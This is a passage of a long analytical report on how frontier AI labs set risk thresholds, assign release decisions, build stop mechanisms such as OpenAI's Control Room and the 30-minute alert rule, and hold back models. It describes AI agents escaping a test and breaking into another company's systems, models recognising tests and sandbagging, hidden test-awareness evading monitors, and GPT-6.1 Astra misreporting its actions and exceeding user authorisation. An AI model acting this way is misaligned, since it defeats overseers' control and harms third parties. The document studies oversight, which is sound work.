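For any score between 41 and 59, the verdict depends on which rule is used. OpenAI's practice resembles the first rule, since it treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. If a company has not chosen a rule in advance, the choice falls to whoever writes up the result, and that person will already know how each rule would affect the launch.

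More testing would narrow the interval, but it may be expensive. If the model kept succeeding 46% of the time, the evaluators would need about 600 attempts to bring the whole interval below 50%. This is easy with short questions and much harder with tasks that take hours or need human volunteers. The attempts also may not be independent. If the model attempted ten tasks ten times each, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together (with a correlation of 0.5), the interval would widen to about 23% to 69%.

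The evaluators also decide what counts as a success. Suppose a model succeeds in 46 of 100 attempts. If a misuser could try twice, and the attempts were independent, the model would succeed at least once about 71% of the time. If a faulty tool caused five of the 54 failures, and the model would otherwise have passed, the score would rise to 51%. An honest evaluator could defend any of these figures, but an executive who reads only "46%, below the threshold" would not know about the others.

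### Where the threshold comes from

Companies usually describe thresholds in words, and specialists turn the words into scores. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a capable, mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One form of the "Critical" threshold is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. No single test measures either threshold, so staff have to combine test scores with estimates of how much faster their colleagues are working.

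The baseline matters as much as the test. For biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with the best free model of the previous month, the added help might look small every time, even if the models together had made a biological weapon much easier to build.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. "Double" means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and algorithms, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

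If progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold a year, and AI tools keep it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress now take one (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and here the gains from AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Someone more worried about how heavily research depends on AI might prefer the other definition. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

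A change in wording can also change a verdict even when the model and its scores stay the same. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now covers models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The company said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes the revision as a relaxation, because the old threshold had covered models that gave attackers significant help. Both may be right. Specialists usually know best which wording describes a danger accurately, so it is hard for anyone else to tell whether a revision makes a threshold more accurate or just more lenient.

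Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models now do too well on them for the scores to give evaluators much information. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. Until evaluators have built harder tests, the rating depends more on their general impression of the evidence.

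### What goes into the report

Findings in OpenAI's capabilities report can determine what the later safeguards report has to show. If evaluators find that a highly capable model can also deceive its overseers or sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI requires a case for the safeguards that holds up against this ability. The evaluators can therefore make the safeguard team's job much harder without any authority over that team.

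Anthropic publishes its main reports, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than tying them to individual releases. They cover its public models and the riskier internal ones. In-house experts assess the risks and draft each report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and executives then approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could recognise the change if an executive softened a finding.

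The misalignment section of the 186-page August 2026 report rests on eight main claims, many graded in words such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The experts who draft the report propose the rating using judgement rather than a formula, so anyone who wants a different one has to argue against their reading of the evidence.

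Experts can only report on what they have thought to examine. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off the filters meant to block help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. The setting also switched off logging, so the monitoring systems received no record of these conversations. Anthropic had not treated the platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely.

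Outside reviewers may notice such gaps if they are given enough information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

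CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and still needs approval to publish.

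### Who can stop the work

Most of the judgements described so far influence someone else's decision. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI introduced several rules that let people lower in the organisation, and sometimes software, stop work themselves.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety between research, staff use and release, asking whether all the protections together are adequate for the model's capabilities and access. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping the model in sealed environments, so the judgement of security engineers carries particular weight. Once the model has wider access, more depends on whether it behaves as intended, which evaluators and safety researchers assess. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so some may not go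 beyond the specialists who made them.

Safety cases extend this control to training. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the company's guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. Because a safety case covers only a stated use, a case for training a model in a sealed environment gives little basis for deciding whether staff should use the model on the company's network, and a specialist can fairly ask for a new case.

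Specialists have the clearest right to stop work after a serious alert. OpenAI announced a rule for this in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and evaluation, and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

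Doubt is therefore enough to justify a pause, and anyone who wants to continue has to prove that nothing is wrong. Half an hour also leaves little time to take the matter to a senior executive. In terms of the earlier example with silent reviewers, silence counts as refusal. The rule is weaker because OpenAI only "expects" the teams to act, and because one of the teams that decide is the research team, which would lose time through a pause.

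False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose the monitors send 20 serious alerts in a month, of which one is real, and the teams clear 15 of the false ones in time. They then pause five activities, four of them needlessly. After a few such months, colleagues will probably press them to accept weaker proof that an alert is false. The people who calibrate the monitors therefore strongly influence how long the rule stays strict.

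Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, controls whether research jobs can use models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number from Control Room, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to end the job, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

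Starting a job is thus harder than stopping one. The arrangement also moves power away from the teams that run the jobs. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because research teams keep changing their own code, so a critical protection would be less reliable there. A research team can leave its program running after a stop, but the program gets no more answers from the model. The engineers who maintain the central service have become important to everybody's work, rather like Crozier's maintenance workers, but the engineers have much less freedom to decide when to help.

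Control Room covers research, including evaluations, while OpenAI takes down public models through separate systems. Ending a research job does not in itself block a product launch, but it may do so temporarily if the job was a test that the launch requires.

### Tests that models recognise

All these procedures depend on the assumption that test results indicate how a model will behave later, but models sometimes recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

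Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. Suppose a model completes 46% of tasks, and evaluators suspect that it deliberately failed up to a fifth of the rest. The upper estimate is then about 57%, which is above the 50% threshold. That result depends on the evaluators' estimate of a fifth, which they cannot derive from the score.

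In September 2026 OpenAI also recommended tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which this should block further work. A specialist could then halt a training run because its tests were no longer informative, even if every result looked good. But the easiest cases for evaluators to count are those in which a model writes that it suspects a test. If developers trained models to stop mentioning tests, the count would fall even though the models still recognised them.

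### When models do the judging

Automation moves some judgements from specialists to models. Under the 30-minute rule, simple detectors pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the evidence before anyone learns of the activity. The teams' right to pause work therefore applies only after software has raised an alert. When Anthropic investigated the failure of its biological filters, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to review the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and people read 62 closely. Nobody could have read 133 million conversations, but the finding of no clear misuse depends largely on which ones the model flagged.

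Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the August Risk Report was. The review found the report mostly candid but made three criticisms: one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

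Mythos 5 has no career to protect, so as a reviewer it might raise points that an employee would keep to herself. But Anthropic trained it, and it was among the models whose risks the report assessed. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence for models advanced enough to automate AI research, because by then AI systems may have produced much of the analysis and might have manipulated it. Specialists keep real authority over such reviews only while some of them can still check the work.

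### When crossing a threshold is expensive

When crossing a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, people have a reason to find that a model has not crossed it. Anthropic made this argument in 2026. If a model scores 46 against a threshold of 50, and being judged over the threshold would mean months of extra security work, everyone who wants to launch will favour the rule that goes by the measured score. The evaluators may come to favour it too, without any dishonesty, because the evidence is consistent with either answer and judging the model to be over the threshold would make them unpopular.

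The wording of a finding can affect whether work on a model continues, as OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the threshold in cybersecurity. It suspended much of the work on the model but continued training and evaluations that met stricter security requirements. The company may have regarded those requirements as the safeguards its framework calls for, but a firm finding would still have made it harder to continue.

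Anthropic responded to the problem by making its thresholds less binding. Since February 2026 its policy has called for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, instead of a fixed list of safeguards for each future level of ability. The policy also presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time and that everything now depends on trust. Yet in *Anthropic Risk Report* the same writer, at first sceptical of the new reports, praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming information when it did not have to.

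Evaluators can write more frankly when a bad finding does not automatically stop a product, but the finding then has less influence on the decision. A company can reduce this conflict by deciding how to treat borderline scores before testing begins, or by having the results judged by people whose bonuses and friendships do not depend on the launch.

Another possible remedy is a measure that leaves less room for interpretation. For example, companies could agree not to build models with a perplexity below a set limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is its inverse, 4.

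A limit on perplexity would reduce evaluators' discretion by replacing a choice among many tests with a single calculation. Someone would still have to choose the texts, and that choice would affect the result because a model may predict computer code far better than poetry. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. Specialists would therefore have to decide when a model with an acceptable figure was dangerous anyway, and argue their case against a limit that had already been agreed.

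### Whether the results changed anything

Published procedures show who tests, who writes and who may pause a job, but not whether the results changed a decision. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess whether it decided well. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many stops followed false alerts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published procedures whether staff use such a mechanism every week or have never dared to use it.

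Even a decision that fits the evaluators' findings may have other causes. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release a powerful internal model, which it calls Model 2. A worrying test result could explain this, but so could high running costs or a better model due a few months later. Determining whether the evaluators influenced the decision would require knowing what the executives intended before they read the evaluators' report.

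## Written rules on who recommends, decides and can veto

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published rules for releasing their most capable models. Under these rules, evaluators and other technical staff have at most a right to be heard before somebody else decides. The companies differ more in how clearly they name the person who decides and in whether anyone can reverse the decision.

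The comparison below uses the rules in force in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other four companies, it mostly follows *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which examined the versions then in force.

| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evaluators, sometimes outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board and its safety committee | No release while the remaining risk is too high |
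| Anthropic | In-house experts | The same experts, after comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | Officer approves relevant releases; no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind | Own staff, with optional outside advice | Unclear | Corporate governance bodies | Unclear | Above a critical level, public release waits for an accepted safety case |
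| Microsoft | Own staff | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Unclear | Release needs approval |
| Meta | Own staff, with outside experts where relevant | Staff from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Development stops if safeguards fail against the gravest risks |
| xAI | Own staff, possibly outside experts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No binding pause |

Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Microsoft names risk owners, the people who answer for a particular risk. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but does not say what the job involves. Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could be made up of safety researchers or lawyers. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's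 might not qualify. xAI makes the weakest commitment, because even temporarily shutting down a dangerous system is optional.

Other developers have chosen different arrangements. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's board can only reverse a decision. The Emirati company G42 has a governance board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its general counsel, its head of responsible AI and its head of technology risk. All four work on risk or law, and none runs a product. At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any result above a critical threshold to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and a lawyer. This rule requires the team to inform people outside model development, but it does not give them a veto.

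### OpenAI's advisers and its nonprofit board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evaluators' reports. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, even when members disagree. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, and expects the role of chair to rotate. An executive who wants a lenient verdict can therefore choose the next chair with that in mind instead of overruling anyone.

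When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the group decides. This power may matter more than the right to recommend, because a model outside the framework needs no capabilities report or safeguards review. But OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible, which makes it easier for the group to ask for another filter than for a six-month delay.

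OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more cautious than the competitor. The company's own staff would judge whether it had met these demanding conditions.

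OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce that risk. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendation. For details of who decides, the document refers to the older Preparedness Framework, in which the chief executive accepts the remaining risk. The chief executive, who is bound by the prohibition, therefore also decides whether it applies.

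A reorganisation at OpenAI in July 2026 changed the chain of command below the executives. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, the safety organisation now reports to Amelia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining the two would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, since objections are easier to act on before a model is finished. But a safety engineer who wants to delay a training run now has to persuade an executive who is also responsible for research.

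The Financial Times reported that, in the same month, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company kept the post of head of preparedness. The dispute matters because the framework assigns tasks to "our team" without guaranteeing that the team has its own manager, budget or route to the board.

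In December 2025, OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced outside cyber defenders to advise it (Coulton, 2025). The governance framework published five months later gives the council no part in release decisions.

The strongest right to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. This right became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when the company needed their consent to restructure. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The agreements also require directors of the for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

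The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company board's meetings. He is a specialist who shares a veto, and his salary does not depend on the executives he may have to overrule. But the committee had only four members in late 2025, and none of them ran evaluations at OpenAI. Because it depends on reports from the people it oversees, the committee has, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority but a low chance of learning the facts for itself.

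The agreements also make this veto harder to remove than anything in the company's framework. OpenAI can redefine a threshold on its own, but the committee can halt a model even if it is below the threshold, old or new.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive approve risk reports and deployment plans. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the officer's other duties, which include reviewing major contracts, seeing that safety work gets enough resources, receiving complaints that rules were broken, and deciding what the policy means in doubtful cases. An officer who can interpret the rules has influence even over releases they would not refuse outright. For instance, the officer could find that a new partnership counts as a deployment and needs another assessment.

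Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints and dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It is therefore unclear how long the officer's refusal to sign would delay a release.

The July policy does not name the current officer. The two earlier officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders of Anthropic, as is its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A co-founder is hard to intimidate and can follow the technical argument. But two co-founders with large shareholdings are likely to want similar things, and reviewers who share aims and evidence tend to make the same mistakes. When Kaplan took over in October 2024, he was also chief science officer, so he helped to build the models whose release he had to approve.

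The board normally learns of a decision after the two decision-makers have made it. They must promptly send the decision, the risk report and colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The board also has a safety and risk committee, but the July policy gives it no separate task.

The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here, because nearly any release looks harmless compared with those of a reckless competitor. But the requirement depends on how the company justifies its decision. If the experts can argue that the model is safe enough in itself, the chief executive and the officer can approve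 the report on their own, so anyone who wants a quick decision has a reason to prefer that argument.

The Trust gained new powers on 29 April 2026. It can now request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers let the trustees obtain a second opinion that the executives did not commission, which should help because the trustees have no laboratory of their own.

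The review's timing makes it less useful for stopping a deployment. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days after that. The comments may therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report, when the model could already have millions of users. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

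The Trust's older power is to elect directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust held a special class of shares that would in time let it elect a majority of the board. The trustees could not cancel a release they disliked, but they could choose directors who might replace the chief executive. Large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

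Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so together they can decide any question that needs a simple majority and block any that needs a supermajority of all votes. Their majority gives them no control over individual releases, on which shareholders do not vote, or over the board seats that the Trust fills through its own shares. It therefore affects safety indirectly, by protecting the founders both from investors who want faster launches and from those who want slower ones.

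Staff can bypass the two decision-makers. An employee who believes the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. An evaluator could use this route if executives skipped a required assessment, but not if they completed it and then ignored her advice, because ignoring her advice breaks no rule.

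### Rewriting the rules

People bound by a release rule can often change it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but the leadership decides, as it does on releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes but need approval from the board, which must first consult the Trust but doesn't have to follow its opinion.

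Rules often change soon after they become inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls, all of which it found had posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety buffer. The new version of the policy relaxed both requirements. Anthropic had reasons for the changes, and few companies publish such a list, but a company that relaxes requirements after missing them is not enforcing them strictly.

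Anthropic made a more disputed change on 31 March 2025, when it withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the time it developed models at the level below. ASLs are the numbered levels into which it groups its safeguards. In May, less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The old rule would have required it to have defined the tests for ASL-4 by then.

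Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, and that defining the next level in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. Its explanation is a fair argument about how to organise tests, but evaluators could have cited the old commitment if the company was about to release a model before they knew how to recognise a more dangerous one. The policy's change log lists the removal of that commitment, while the summary on Anthropic's website includes only the new promise.

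On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection of a model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Security engineers may well agree, but because the change came before the release, they no longer had to show that the model was safe from theft by sophisticated insiders.

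In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a larger commitment, its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. It now argues that safety depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

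The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate or greatly speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that it has contained the danger. In the other, all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If one competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, neither commitment applies. That is also when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest, and when a specialist who wants a pause may most need the support of written rules.

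According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode counts the change among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions aggressively. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for safety, but they do not answer the complaint about the rule, which was that it would have bound Anthropic even when its leaders preferred to go ahead. GovAI, a research organisation, gave the new version a mixed review.

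Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and its six-week delay later that year was voluntary. The rewrite removed a ground on which staff could demand a pause, and strengthened the right of the board and the Trust to be consulted. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how willing directors and trustees are to refuse.

Other companies have also changed their rules around the release of an important model. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds, so an evaluator at xAI could no longer argue that the model had exceeded them.

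OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, after its model Astra had neared a Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it again before any model reached a Critical threshold. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra as its first Critical model under the existing framework. The company therefore had to decide which safeguards would be enough for such a model while it was revising the rules for that decision. This gave its security engineers and safety researchers an unusual chance to shape the rules, though executives would still approve them.

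### How the published rules score

Stelling and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of such rules. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100% if its commitment could hardly be better. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

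The criteria for decision-making ask whether a company names people who own each risk, has a committee of managers devoted to risk, and sets out how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. Further criteria concern advisers who can challenge management, audits, and oversight by the board. The results for the six companies compared earlier include:

| Company | Governance overall | Management risk committee | Go/no-go rules | Board risk committee |
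|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 75% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 25% | 75% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 50% or more | 10% or less |

Companies score much higher for describing how they make decisions than for giving someone the job of challenging those decisions. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for their go/no-go rules. The median score is 0% both for a management risk committee and for an executive risk officer, and seven companies score 0% for internal audit. OpenAI scores 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, partly because leadership can decide without it. Anthropic scores 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer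 makes decisions or is supposed to challenge them. The duties listed in 2026 include both, so the officer may have to review their own decisions.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also depends on governance arrangements such as its officer, its Trust and its protection for staff who speak up. With four areas of risk management weighted equally, Anthropic scores 34% overall and OpenAI 33%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, before it dropped the commitment on pausing and gave the Trust new powers.

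The scores are low partly because the standard is strict. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54% overall, though it would score 75% for governance. Companies could therefore improve their governance by adopting measures that competitors have already put in writing. SaferAI, where the researchers work, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

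The main weakness of the scores as evidence of who decides is that they reward clear rules. A company could score well on its go/no-go rules by stating plainly that the chief executive decides alone after reading a report. Meta scores 75% on this criterion but 15% for governance overall. Clear rules make it easier to know whom to blame for a bad release, but they don't necessarily give specialists any more power to prevent it.

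### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to assign responsibility but let them choose who gets it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The framework must explain how the developer considers risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures this. A company can comply even if its chief executive makes every decision. But breaking a published rule can cost the company up to $1 million per violation, which gives evaluators a new argument against skipping a step.

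A million-dollar fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the embarrassment probably matters more. Companies can also limit what the law covers by separating their legal commitments from their voluntary ones, as OpenAI does with its two frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complains that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If a court treated only the compliance document as the company's legal framework, Anthropic could break its stricter policy without paying a fine.

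New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. After changes she negotiated with legislators, it follows California's approach. Like California's law, it lets companies choose who approves a release.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the largest risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing independent assurance. They must give the support and monitoring role to at least one senior executive who does not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. An officer who was also chief scientist could not fill this role, so the company would need someone else for it.

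The code requires a separation of jobs but does not give the monitoring executive a veto. Companies also have some freedom in assigning oversight. OpenAI has given formal responsibility for overseeing its models' risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the Dublin subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, although engineers in San Francisco design and test them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

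American companies can also let the federal government test a model before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to do in 2024. The agreements gave government specialists early access and a chance to report problems, but left the decision with the company. Even a voluntary review may be hard to ignore, because an executive who released a model against the government's advice would have to explain why if something went wrong. Yeniçağ reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after obtaining official approval. The reviews may therefore give a company's own evaluators more influence when government testers confirm their findings, but could also reduce it, because an executive can answer an internal objection by pointing out that the government raised none.

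### Rights and their use

A written right may go unused, and a company may break a written promise. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A company with few written rules may still have evaluators whom nobody dares to overrule. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish such cases without independent audits.

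Even people who hold a veto may be unwilling to say how they have used it. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The public learned that the committee had requested delays only when he later testified in court.

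## Releases and training runs held back

A held-back model is evidence of specialists' influence only if executives had meant to go ahead and changed their minds because of what the specialists found. The most useful cases are those where a company had set a date, its specialists then reported bad news, and the company postponed as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays in 2026 but usually left out at least one of these facts.

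### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It also went further beyond what users had authorised, proceeding without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes these findings from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 28 September 2026 after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

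Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that cannot open a file can either stop and ask or look for another way in. The second option helps a user who has forgotten a password, but it is unauthorised access if the file belongs to someone else. Somebody at OpenAI had to judge how much unauthorised action to accept in return for the added persistence. Jain's published remarks include neither the scores nor the limit.

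OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI dropped the plan a day before its annual developer conference. The software developer Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, expected the decision to disappoint people whom Anthropic had attracted with its cheaper Opus 5.5.

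The loss was limited, however, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. AP (2026) called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI gave up one trained version but kept most of the work behind it. At the conference, OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which, according to Wheatley (2026), performed similarly to Astra at a much lower price.

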